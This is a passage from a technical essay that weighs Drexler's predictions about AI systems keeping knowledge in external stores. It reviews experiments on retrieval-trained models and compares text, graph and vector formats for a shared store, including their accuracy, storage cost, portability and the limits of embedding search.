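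An external store would avoid some of this trade-off, because the facts in it take up no model parameters. There is some evidence that recalling facts requires a large model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between model size and accuracy on its knowledge test among open-weight models.

Drexler also explains why developers have mostly built general models so far. Experts in a field rarely know how to train AI, and AI companies have found money easier to get than time, specialist knowledge and cooperation between people. He expects AI assistants to help experts build their own models. As an example of coordination, he cites Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

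### How the predictions turned out

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, Drexler wrote that compound AI systems, which combine several components, "have become dominant". His evidence is thin. In a footnote, he quotes Berkeley researchers who made the weaker claim in February 2024 that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. *Beyond Monoliths* (June 2025), a paper that favours teams of specialised models, still described building ever-larger general models as the prevailing approach.

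When a large language model uses web search, runs code and gives parts of a job to copies of itself, together they form a compound system, but most of the system's knowledge may still be in one set of weights.

Barnett was largely right about foundation models. The 15 models that Cheng and colleagues compared came from four companies, and even cheap versions such as GPT-5 mini are smaller general models rather than specialists in one task. Drexler has written less about this concentration. A sympathetic guide to his work, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists it among the questions he leaves underexplored.

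Drexler was right that AI systems would pass work to other software and to each other, but the leading models have not become smaller reasoners that leave most facts to a store. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* presents this change as still to come from emerging advances. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% to 68% in about a year. Some of that increase may come from better recall of facts that earlier models had also stored, but it is not evidence that developers are moving knowledge out of the weights.

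## Does access to a store keep knowledge out of the model?

Drexler claimed in 2019 that a system trained with an efficient outside resource would not itself learn what that resource provides. The most direct test is to train a model with a store, switch the store off and see what the model can still recall. Researchers have done this several times, and the results support a limited version of the claim for facts, but only in models far smaller than the leading ones.

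### Adding a store after training or during it

A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which for one token is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

Suppose a training text says "Napoleon was born in 1769", and we treat "1769" as one token. If the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and training changes the weights to make "1769" more likely next time. After enough repetitions, the weights contain the date. If the model instead trains with a passage about Napoleon in its context, it might give "1769" a probability of 90%. The loss is then about 0.1, and memorising the date would reduce it very little.

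Developers usually add retrieval after training, when the weights already contain the knowledge, and attaching a store doesn't remove it. The store can still be useful, even if it overlaps heavily with the weights. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then gave them five retrieved passages with each test question. Some stores contained documents the model hadn't been trained on, and others contained its own training data. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from the training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving from new documents. Evidently, a model can't always use the information in a document it was trained on.

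The paper describes the benefit with a scaling law, an equation for how error changes with size. Leaving out the units, it is:

error = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

P(N, D) is the error without a store for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, and R is the number of tokens in the store. The other letters are constants fitted to each test. For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, δ is about 0.6, so a model ten times as large, with the same store and the same number of training tokens per parameter, gets about a quarter of the benefit from the store (10^(−0.6) ≈ 0.25).

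Large models can still benefit from a store. Error here depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. When Singh and colleagues instead counted correct choices on multiple-choice tests, larger and better-trained models generally gained more. Fairly small stores provided most of the benefit. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain, although the simple search method they used may have limited what larger stores could add.

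### How many facts fit in the weights

Drexler expected that pressure to keep models small would push out knowledge duplicated in the store. The strength of that pressure depends on how much space facts take up. A store of 10 billion facts at 100 bits each would take up 10¹² bits, or 125 GB on disk.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so these facts would need 500 billion parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.6 bits, which would lower the requirement to about 280 billion.

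The 2-bit figure comes from facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.) and still holds when each parameter is stored in only 8 bits. The 3.6-bit figure comes from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters that memorised random data, which contains no patterns to learn, so the 2-bit figure is the better guide for facts. Neither figure applies to every model, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter on random data with its own models and training method. At that rate, 10 billion facts would need about 1.25 trillion parameters.

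Disk space is cheaper than parameters, but a searchable store also needs an index. Search vectors for 10 billion facts, compressed to 96 bytes each, would take up 960 GB, nearly eight times as much space as the facts themselves.

These figures suggest that limited capacity alone gives little reason for a large model to leave out any particular fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a 100-bit fact needs 50 parameters out of perhaps hundreds of billions. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues found that models kept memorising until they reached capacity.

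Models still fail to learn many rare facts, but often for a different reason. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. The model got only 17% right for the elements mentioned least in its training data. It had ample room for all 118 atomic numbers, which fit into 826 bits (7 bits each). The paper attributes such failures to training on unrelated documents, which overwrites what the model learned from the few relevant ones. An estimate cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also shows how much repetition matters. Memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters even if the model went through the data 100 times.

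### RETRO and the model that lost its retriever

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, the first large experiment with retrieval during training. RETRO divides text into short chunks. Before the model writes each chunk, software finds passages in the store that resemble the previous chunk. A small additional network, the encoder, turns these passages into vectors that the main model can use at several of its layers.

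With a store of 2 trillion tokens, RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on a standard collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters. The store was switched on during the comparison, so the result doesn't show what the weights contained. Some of the improvement also came from test text that overlapped with text in the store, according to later work cited in *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024). This overlap weakens the result as evidence for smaller models with large stores.

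A later result from Nvidia seems to contradict Drexler. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) continued training an ordinary model of 43 billion parameters with RETRO's method, which brought it to 48 billion. They then trained it to follow instructions and removed the encoder. Across eight sets of questions, the model scored on average 7% higher without the encoder, and 6% higher with it, than a similar model that had never trained with retrieval.

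But this was a poor test of where facts are stored. The model processed 1.1 trillion tokens before retrieval began and only 100 billion afterwards, so most of its opportunity to memorise facts came before retrieval. The test questions also came with relevant passages in the context. Wang and colleagues suggest that retrieval training made the model better at using such passages, and it could keep that skill without the encoder.

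### Training with retrieval from the start

In a cleaner experiment, Samuel and colleagues trained small models from scratch to fill in missing words in 400 million words of Wikipedia. Half of the models also received a paraphrase of the complete passage, which stood in for a perfect search result. After training, the team replaced the part that read the paraphrases with a very simple component so that the rest of the model would still work. They also trained versions with random, irrelevant text in place of some of the paraphrases.

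The largest models had 98 million parameters. Their scores without retrieval were as follows (higher is better):

| Test | Trained without retrieval | Irrelevant text half the time | Always a good paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia | 53.6 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| Facts from a reading test | 32.1 | 23.2 | 15.8 |
| Sentence structure | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Understanding long passages | 46.0 | 43.2 | 37.5 |

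This is probably the closest test of Drexler's claim, because nothing stopped the models from memorising the facts. They learned fewer facts when they could rely on the paraphrase, and the effect was weaker when retrieval was unreliable. They also became slightly better at grammar, perhaps because they had more capacity left for it. However, they still recalled many facts, so the store only partly replaced knowledge in the weights.

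The decline on long passages is a more serious problem, because understanding a text is a skill developers would want to keep in the model. Samuel and colleagues think the models learned to rely on the paraphrase to connect distant parts of a text. The experiment's design may exaggerate this problem. A real store would rarely contain a paraphrase of the passage a user had just written, so the model would have to learn to make those connections itself.

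### Removing the reward for memorising

Limited-memory language models prevent memorisation more directly. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used GPT-4o to mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They then trained a smaller model on these examples and used it to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769.

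The new model trained on the same text with the lookups written into it. When it reached Napoleon's birth date, it had to learn to write the query, but the date itself did not count towards the loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(token), summed over every token except the looked-up facts

Training did not penalize a wrong guess about the date, so it did not reward storing the date in the weights. When someone uses the model, it writes the query, and software copies the answer from the database into the context.

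The largest of these models had 382 million parameters. One test measured the percentage of claims in its short biographies that a trusted source supported. The model scored 31.9% with the database on and 12.8% with it off, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. On a test of completing factual statements, switching off the database lowered the model's score from 58.1% to 38.5%, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%.

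The weights therefore contained fewer facts than an ordinary model's, but 38.5% is still a lot. The model can guess some answers, since a person with an Italian name was probably born in Italy. The marking is also imperfect. If a fact appears 1,000 times in the training text and the software misses 5% of those appearances, the model still has 50 chances to memorise it.

Four of the same researchers worked on a newer version, described by Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*. Its entries are phrases copied from documents, each linked to its source. Instead of writing a query in words, the model searches with one of its own internal vectors. A version with 360 million parameters trained on 90 billion tokens of web text, and the researchers compared it with an ordinary model trained on the same text:

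| Test | Ordinary model | New model with store | New model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Less famous people and things | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Supported claims in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

On SimpleQA Verified, this tiny model with its store scored about as well as the far larger GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also far larger. This is good evidence that a small model can use a large store well. The evidence that it keeps facts out of the weights comes mainly from the trivia and statement tests, where the ordinary model had learned enough to allow a comparison. On obscure facts, both models knew almost nothing without a store. On the biographies, the new model with its store off did better than the ordinary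 one, so the separation isn't equally clear on every test.

The model did not always search when doing so would have helped. Forcing it to look something up before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points. Sharing the store would take extra work because the search vectors come from this particular model. Another model could use the same phrases but would need its own index. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update the index when developers fine-tune the original model.

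Deleting facts from the database is another way to check whether the model itself holds them. Zhao and colleagues used profiles of 200 fictional authors, which no earlier training could have covered. After they deleted the entries on some authors, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never received those entries, and the model's other abilities did not decline. During training, the model's loss on the stored facts also stayed high, whereas an ordinarily trained model's loss fell quickly as it memorised them. This is stronger evidence than a failure to answer, because a model can store a fact without being able to recall it.

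### Trained memories that people can't read

Other researchers separate knowledge from the main model but keep it in trained parameters. Apple's design sorts 3.2 billion web documents into a four-level tree of topics, with 16 broad topics at the top and each topic splitting into 16 narrower ones at the next level. Each topic can have its own block of parameters, which changes mainly when the model is trained on documents about that topic. For a question about tellurium, software might fetch the blocks for science, chemistry and the chemical elements, and attach them to the model. The fetched blocks add about 10% to the model's size.

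The topic blocks raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the least-mentioned elements from 17% to 83%. To check that the topics mattered, Pouransari and colleagues also trained a general-purpose block of the same size. On questions that needed specific knowledge, the model scored 54.9% with the topic blocks and 51.3% with the general-purpose block. On common knowledge, the scores were almost equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

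Having the blocks available probably did not make the main model learn much less. A model with 410 million parameters scored 41.8% on specific knowledge with only the general-purpose block, while a standard model with the same amount of training scored 41.1%. The blocks seem to have added facts that a small model would otherwise have failed to learn. The main model had already completed half of its training before it received the blocks, and a smaller version that had them from the beginning did slightly worse. Developers therefore have a practical reason to let a model learn some facts first, which works against strictly separating knowledge from the model.

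DeepSeek tested a related idea on much larger models in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Its system, Engram, is a table of vectors built into the model, and software uses the last two or three tokens to find rows in it. After "Alexander the Great", for example, the software fetches vectors that training has associated with that phrase, and the model computes how much weight to give them.

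The experiment compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. In one, the table replaced some of the ordinary weights. That model scored higher on trivia (50.7% against 48.8%), but its lead was larger on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.9% against 50.9%). It may have reasoned better because it had more layers left for reasoning after identifying names and common phrases. Measurements of the models' internal vectors suggest that its fifth layer did work similar to that of about the twelfth layer in the other model.

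When the researchers switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original values, while reading comprehension kept 81–93%. This suggests that the table held much of the factual knowledge. But the model had never trained without the table, so some of the drop may have come from the sudden change. The best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the parameters that the model uses on only some tokens, and giving it too many hurt performance, so the findings don't show that all knowledge should move out of the model.

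These designs differ in how much control they give people:

| System | Largest model tested | What the outside part holds | Can people read it? | Can people correct a fact in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO and InstructRetro | 48 billion parameters | Passages of text | Yes | Yes |
| Limited-memory models | 382 million when trained from scratch | Short facts in words | Yes | Yes |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | Phrases linked to their sources | Yes, except the search vectors | Yes |
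| Apple's memory blocks | 1.4 billion, plus 21 billion in the blocks | Parameters sorted by topic | No | Only by retraining or removing a block |
| Engram | 40 billion, including the table | Vectors for short phrases | No | No simple way, since phrases can share rows |

The largest experiments are weak evidence that a store people can read keeps knowledge out of the model. InstructRetro used a readable store, but its model was first trained in the ordinary way, and people can't read Engram's table. Limited-memory models have readable stores and show the clearest separation between the model and the knowledge in the store, but they are tiny.

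Trained memories have advantages that may lead developers to prefer them. Apple's memory blocks needed less computation than simple retrieval from Wikipedia and, with the largest model, scored higher on specific knowledge (52.4% against 49.2%). A more sophisticated retrieval system might have done better, and combining the blocks with retrieval worked best for the middle-sized model. DeepSeek kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary computer memory, which slowed the model by less than 3%.

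Some work moves knowledge from a store back into parameters. *MLP Memory* (2025) trains an extra network to imitate the results of searching a large store, so that developers can discard the store. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) trains a similar memory on much more data and finds that it helps most with tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) combines trained memories with a separate store to which people can add facts. The model learns which trained memories to use for each token, but the store is not part of that choice. The store might be empty during training, and the model would then learn to ignore it. This is the reverse of Drexler's claim and is just as important for shared stores, because training without a useful store does not teach a model to depend on one.

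### Skills that depend on remembered facts

Grammar seems to need few specific facts, since the models trained with paraphrases remembered less but handled sentence structure slightly better. School mathematics may not need many either. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a small model trained on 40 billion different tokens, a fraction of the trillions that developers normally use. The model did well on two mathematics tests and reasonably well on a test of general knowledge. The paper interprets this as a partial separation of reasoning from factual knowledge, although the model had no store and its training data were mostly worked tasks.

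Reading a long text is harder to separate from knowledge. Suppose a story says that Maria landed at Heathrow and later mentions "her first night in London". A reader who knows that Heathrow serves London will easily connect the two. A model without that fact could look it up, but only if it detected that something was missing. A novel contains thousands of such connections, and searching for each one would be slow.

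Common sense has the same problem, because people use it constantly. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, better search queries helped on tests that needed a lot of knowledge but made little difference on the others. They conclude that reasoning tasks still need model capacity, however good the search is.

Apple's results fit Drexler's division, with common sense in the weights and detailed knowledge in the store. Fetching the right topic blocks mattered for specific knowledge but hardly at all for common knowledge. The hard cases are rarely useful facts that a model needs before it can generate the right question, such as the effect of grapefruit juice on simvastatin. None of these experiments tested such cases.

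### A test at the largest scale

A model with a trillion parameters would be about 2,600 times as large as the largest limited-memory model trained from scratch. Results at that size could be better or worse. A larger model has room to store more of the facts that the marking software misses, and it can infer many facts from others. But it might be better at deciding when to search, which was one of the main weaknesses of the small models.

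A convincing test would train two very large models on the same text with the same amount of computation. One would train normally, while the other could read a store from the start and would get no reward for memorising its contents. Researchers would then need to make three comparisons.

With the store off, the second model should recall far fewer facts. Ordinary questions alone wouldn't establish this, because Calderon and Yona found that leading models store many facts that they can't directly recall. Researchers would also have to prompt the model with text that resembles the original documents and give it time to reason.

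With the store on, the second model should match the first on difficult mathematics, long documents and scientific problems that require connecting distant subjects. If it fell behind on these, and the gap grew with model size, that would be good evidence that reasoning depends on knowledge in the weights. Both models should have access to the store in this comparison, since otherwise the second could score higher just by having more information.

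Finally, researchers should make the second model smaller until its reasoning gets worse. If it could lose half of its parameters and still match the first model, Drexler's hope for smaller systems that share a large store would look realistic. If it needed nearly all of them, a store could still make facts easier to correct but would not allow much smaller models.

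## Should a shared store hold text, graphs or vectors?

A model that relies on a store for facts has to read its entries, so their format matters. A shop's refund rule could be stored as a sentence ("We give refunds within 14 days, except on sale items"), as two links in a graph (*shop → refund period → 14 days* and *sale items → refundable → no*), or as a few vectors that carry roughly the same meaning for a particular model. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model reads text, while Drexler's Large Knowledge Models (LKMs) would give it vectors.

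So far, stored vectors have mainly improved speed. They haven't clearly made answers more accurate, they take up far more space than text, and they usually work with only one model. These limits favour a store that keeps text as its main copy and builds vectors and graphs from it.

### Passages stored as vectors

He, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *CLaRa*, describe a system from Apple that is probably the closest to an LKM. It works in four steps:

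1. **Learning what to keep.** A language model writes questions, answers and paraphrases for 2 million Wikipedia documents. A compressor learns to turn each document into a few vectors, and a generator learns to produce the answers and paraphrases from those vectors alone.
2. **Compressing the store.** Software adds a few blank slots to the end of each passage and runs the compressor over the whole text. The vectors that it computes at the blank slots become the stored entry. At 16-fold compression, a 96-token passage becomes six vectors.
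3. **Searching.** Another part of the system turns the user's question into the same number of vectors, and software compares them with the stored entries by cosine.
4. **Answering.** The generator receives the question and the vectors of the best entries, but none of their text.

A final round of training adjusts the retriever and the generator together, while the stored vectors stay fixed. If a passage helps the generator produce the right answer, training makes the retriever more likely to return similar passages, so nobody has to label which passages are relevant.

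The table compares CLaRa with the best text-based system in the paper, both using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. The scores measure how many words each system's answer shares with the correct one.

| Test questions | Best text system | CLaRa, 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two articles) | 47.9 | 47.6 |
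| 2WikiMultihopQA (facts from several articles) | 43.7 | 44.7 |
| MuSiQue (longer chains of facts) | 25.3 | 18.0 |
| Average | 42.0 | 40.3 |

CLaRa's compressed vectors nearly match text on three tests and do much worse on the fourth. Small differences mean little because the text scores come from an earlier paper. An ordinary search narrowed Wikipedia to 20 passages before CLaRa chose among them, so the experiment didn't test whether the vectors could search a very large store.

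Vectors did better than plain text in a separate test that gave every method the same five passages. Mistral-7B answered 37.7% of questions correctly from plain text and 39.9% from vectors at 4-fold compression. The paper suggests that compression removes irrelevant material. The generator's extra training on question answering may also have helped.

However, compression did lose useful detail. When the researchers made sure the right passage was among the candidates, one version of CLaRa scored 67.6 at 4-fold compression and 60.1 at 16-fold. The loss is harder to see in the main results because a system can't use details from a passage its search missed.

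### Facts stored as pairs of vectors

KBLaM, a Microsoft system, starts from a knowledge graph. Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, store each fact as a name, a property and a value, such as (shop, refund period, 14 days), and insert it into the part of a language model called attention. In attention, each token has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vectors of other tokens. The model then mixes in the value vectors of those tokens, giving more weight to closer matches. KBLaM makes each stored fact look like one more token:

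1. A sentence encoder turns "the refund period of the shop" into a key and "14 days" into a value.
2. Small trained adapters convert both vectors into the form that each layer of the language model uses.
3. As the model reads a question, it compares each token's query with the keys of all the stored facts and mixes in the values that match.

The weight of a fact is proportional to:

e^(query · key / √D)

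D is the length of the vectors. The exponential makes a good match count for much more than a mediocre one.

The stored facts don't affect each other's vectors, so an operator can correct one fact by replacing its pair of vectors. The computation needed to read the facts grows in proportion to their number, whereas with ordinary text in the context it grows with the square of the length. KBLaM could use more than 10,000 facts on a single 80 GB processor, while the text version ran out of memory at a few hundred.

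On invented facts like those in its training data, KBLaM answered about as well as a model given all the facts as text in its context. It did worse on facts from the emails of the energy company Enron, but still did better than a model with no store. The researchers didn't compare it with text RAG, which would have selected a few relevant facts and avoided most of the memory problem.

KBLaM also has trouble with exact wording. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable for descriptions but a problem for names and numbers. For example, a model that recalls a refund period as "about two weeks" could give a customer the wrong deadline.

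### Faster reading with the text still available

A system can use vectors for most of what it reads and keep the text for when exact words matter. *REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) splits retrieved passages into pieces of, for example, 16 tokens. A small encoder turns each piece into one vector, and a connecting layer converts the vector into a form the language model can read. Another trained component chooses which pieces the model receives as full text.

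If the system uses full text for 10% of the pieces and vectors 16 times shorter for the rest, the input is 6.4 times shorter than the original, since 1 ÷ (0.9/16 + 0.1) = 6.4. A refund system could use vectors for the policy's history and text for the sentence that contains "14 days".

When REFRAG loaded about 16,000 tokens of passages from a store entirely as vectors, it began its answer 16.5 times sooner than a model reading the text. It still began 8.6 times sooner when it computed the vectors on the spot, so much of the gain doesn't require stored vectors.

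At 32 tokens per vector, the speedup rose to about 31 times, and REFRAG predicted text about as well as an earlier compression method. The paper reports no loss of accuracy on practical tasks compared with ordinary LLaMA models, although models that read the full text were expected to predict text best.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) compress a whole collection of documents for one model. A model that reads a long text normally keeps key and value vectors for every token. A Cartridge is a much smaller set of these vectors, trained in advance without changing the model.

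Training the Cartridge to predict the documents word for word let the model recite them perfectly but made it bad at answering other questions. The researchers therefore had the model write questions about the documents and answer them with the full text available, then trained the Cartridge to reproduce those answers. On average, the results matched those from reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. A Cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook helped a model translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources.

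A Cartridge works well when many people ask about the same documents. It is less suitable for a store that people need to correct, because a Cartridge has no separate entry for each fact. If one page of the textbook changed, developers would have to retrain the Cartridge.

### Moving a store to another model

Text is much more portable than stored vectors. Models from Apple, Meta or Microsoft can read the same sentence equally well, but each model learns its own way of representing meaning as vectors.

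| System | What the store holds | What a different language model would need | How to correct one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLaRa | A few vectors per passage | A new compressor and new vectors, or a trained translator | Compress the passage again |
| REFRAG | One vector per piece of text, with the text available | A new connecting layer and more training | Edit the text and encode the piece again |
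| KBLaM | Two vectors per fact | New adapters, but the sentence encoder's vectors can stay | Replace the pair |
| Cartridges | Trained vectors for a whole collection | A new Cartridge | Train the Cartridge again |

CLaRa has separate versions for Mistral-7B and Phi4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model. KBLaM comes closest to a shared format, because its sentence encoder is independent of the language model that uses the facts. Several models, each with its own adapters, could use one set of vectors. But they would all depend on the same encoder, which OpenAI runs as a commercial service. If OpenAI withdrew it, nobody could add new facts in a compatible form, and the operators would have to encode the whole store again.

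If a store keeps its text, its operator can always encode that text again for a new model, but this takes about a third as much computation as training the model on the same text. Encoding only requires computing the model's output. Training also requires working backwards to adjust the weights, and the two steps together take about three times as much computation as the first alone. An operator could re-encode the store occasionally, but not every time one of the models using it changed.

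### The cost of storing vectors

Text is very compact. A token of English takes about 4 bytes, so 100 tokens take about 400. Inside Meta's Llama 3, each word has a vector of 4,096 numbers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean*. At 2 bytes per number, one such vector for each of the 100 tokens takes:

100 × 4,096 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

Uncompressed, the vectors take up 2,048 times as much space as the text. Compressing them 16-fold reduces this to 51,200 bytes, which is still 128 times the text. Even at 128-fold compression, the strongest tested in CLaRa, vectors of this length would take up 16 times as much space as the text. One vector would have to hold 2,048 tokens, or about three pages, to take up no more space than the text it replaces.

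The choice between text and vectors hardly matters for a store the size of Wikipedia. Twenty-one million passages of 100 tokens take up 8.4 GB as text and about 1.1 TB as vectors with 16-fold compression, and either fits on one ordinary disk. A store of 10 trillion tokens would take up 40 TB as text and about 5,100 TB as vectors with the same compression. A large technology company could afford to store that many vectors, but a university library or a small charity probably couldn't.

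Drexler would use the shared vocabulary of standard vectors from his 2021 proposal. Each of the six vectors for a passage would be stored as a two-byte pointer into the vocabulary, for a total of 12 bytes. A vocabulary of 65,536 vectors would take up about 540 MB, but a system needs only one copy.

Six 16-bit pointers hold only 96 bits of information. English text carries very roughly 1 bit per letter, so a 100-token passage contains several hundred bits, and six pointers can't preserve all of its detail.

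A better version would describe each vector as a mixture of standard ones. *LLMs and Beyond* notes that a vector inside a language model can be broken down into dozens of weighted concepts from a vocabulary of millions. Suppose each vector needs 50 concepts, with 3 bytes to identify each one and 1 byte for its weight. A vector then takes 200 bytes, and a 100-token passage at 16-fold compression takes about 1,250 bytes, or three times as much as the text. If this worked, storage would no longer be a serious objection, but Drexler doesn't measure how much meaning the mixture loses.

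Shorter vectors also save space, but shortening them too far can make them inaccurate. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers comparisons such as "Is A more similar to B or to C?" It proves that for some data, vectors with too small a fraction of the necessary dimensions do no better than placing every item on a single line, which gets only half of the comparisons right. Operators who shorten their vectors should therefore test their accuracy carefully.

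### What graphs do better

A graph is most useful when a question depends on exact relationships. One of CLaRa's test questions asks how many yards the nephew of Ivory Lee Brown gained in his 2004 season. One passage explains that Brown, an American football player, is the uncle of Adrian Peterson. Another records that Peterson gained 1,925 yards, but doesn't mention Brown. A search for Brown's name might find only the first passage. In a graph, software can follow two links:

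*Ivory Lee Brown → nephew → Adrian Peterson → yards in 2004 → 1,925*

Graphs are also better for making complete lists. Weller and colleagues discuss the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". A graph database can find every novel linked to 1849 and every novel linked to George Sand, then combine the two lists. An embedding search needs one vector that is close to all of these novels and far from the rest, even though a novel from 1849 and one by Sand may have nothing else in common.

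The LIMIT test is easy for a database but hard for most embedding models. It pairs 50,000 short descriptions of what people like with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct descriptions. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. In a graph, each preference is a single link, such as *Jon → likes → apples*, which software can look up exactly.

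But most knowledge doesn't come in this form, and turning text into a graph loses some of it. "Judging by two small trials, drug A probably lowers blood pressure in older adults" might become *drug A → lowers → blood pressure*. The link is easy to search for, but it omits the doubt, the trials and the age group. Software could record these details with more links, as Drexler's 2021 design does with vectors attached, but that would make the graph harder to build and query.

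Building a graph from documents also takes a lot of work. A language model has to read every document, identify the entities and relationships, and recognise that "the shop", "our store" and the company's legal name refer to the same thing. Its mistakes add up when a question needs several links. When the refund policy changes, software must find and delete the old link, or the graph will contain two refund periods.

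When a single fact in one passage answers the question, a graph adds work and another chance of error. It also helps little with questions that call for an explanation, such as "Why doesn't the shop refund sale items?" A graph works best as an index to the text, with each link pointing to the sentence that supports it. Software can then follow the links to the right passage, where the model can read any doubts and exceptions.

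### Room for meanings and limits on search

Drexler's figure of more than 10²⁰ distinct vectors in 4,096 dimensions is correct and consistent with the limit that Weller and colleagues proved on embedding search, because keeping entries distinct is easier than retrieving every possible group of them. Suppose a store has four entries, with vectors pointing north, east, south and west on a flat map. They are easy to tell apart, and a query pointing north-east returns the north and east entries. But no query can return north and south as its top two. A query closer to one is further from the other, and east or west always scores at least as well as the lower-scoring of north and south.

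A third dimension solves the problem. If the four vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces), a query pointing at the middle of any edge returns the two vectors at its ends. Each of the six possible pairs is joined by an edge, so there is a query that returns each pair.

For larger stores, suppose there are n entries and each query should return k of them. Weller and colleagues showed that if every possible group of k has a query that finds it, the number of groups can't exceed:

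(1 + 1/γ)^d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and 2γ is the gap between the scores of the worst correct entry and the best incorrect one. The table shows the minimum number of dimensions for a gap of 0.2:

| Correct entries per query | Store of 1 million | Store of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 425 | 713 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 6,177 |

These are minimums, and real systems may need many more. For 100 entries and two correct results, the formula gives 4 dimensions, but the researchers needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers. Extrapolating from small experiments like this, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough to retrieve every possible pair from about 250 million documents.

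That estimate probably reflects the training method as well as the geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a different method produced working vectors with far fewer dimensions. They also proved that the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible gap grows in proportion to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of entries in the store and k is the number of correct entries per question. If k is small, growing a store from a million entries to a trillion only roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed.

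Without a required minimum gap between scores, the limit almost disappears. About five dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair of entries from a store of any size, but in the known construction the scores differ by extremely small amounts. Rounding the numbers or changing a few words in an entry could change the results, so in practice reliable search requires extra dimensions.

Vector spaces usually have enough room, so embedding searches may fail because models turn questions into poor query vectors. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested 20 collections of questions and documents. For each question, they used the correct documents to calculate the best query vector they could find. Searching the existing document vectors with these queries found at least 95% of the correct documents in nearly every collection. The query vectors that trained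 models produced from the questions rarely found more than 50%, and often found less than 25%.

The models had learned the training questions but not a general rule. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, the larger of two models found 98% of the correct documents for questions from its training data and 25% for new ones. On LIMIT, it found all the correct documents for its training questions but only 7% for new ones. A model that gives each document several vectors scored 99.8% on the same new questions, probably because it can match individual words.

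An LKM therefore needs both room for every concept and a way to turn a question into a vector near the right bundles, which may be harder than storing them. Text RAG has the same problem when it searches by embedding, but it can also search for words. On the original LIMIT test, a standard keyword search scored almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by nearly 90%. The two methods fail on different questions, and a store that keeps only vectors can't use keyword search.

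### Can people read what the machines read?

Drexler argues that vector stores would be easier to understand than a model's weights. He has a good case for this, and KBLaM gives it some practical support. People can look at KBLaM's attention weights to see which facts it drew on, and it usually gave the highest weight to the fact that answered the question.

Researchers can know which entry a model used without knowing what the entry contains. They can get a rough idea by finding the words closest to a vector in the model's output layer. For the question about Ivory Lee Brown's nephew, this method produced "NFL" and "Oklahoma", which weren't in the question but are correct clues to Adrian Peterson. It also produced "Howard", "Neil" and "Kentucky". A reader could guess from this list that the vectors concern American football, but not who is related to whom.

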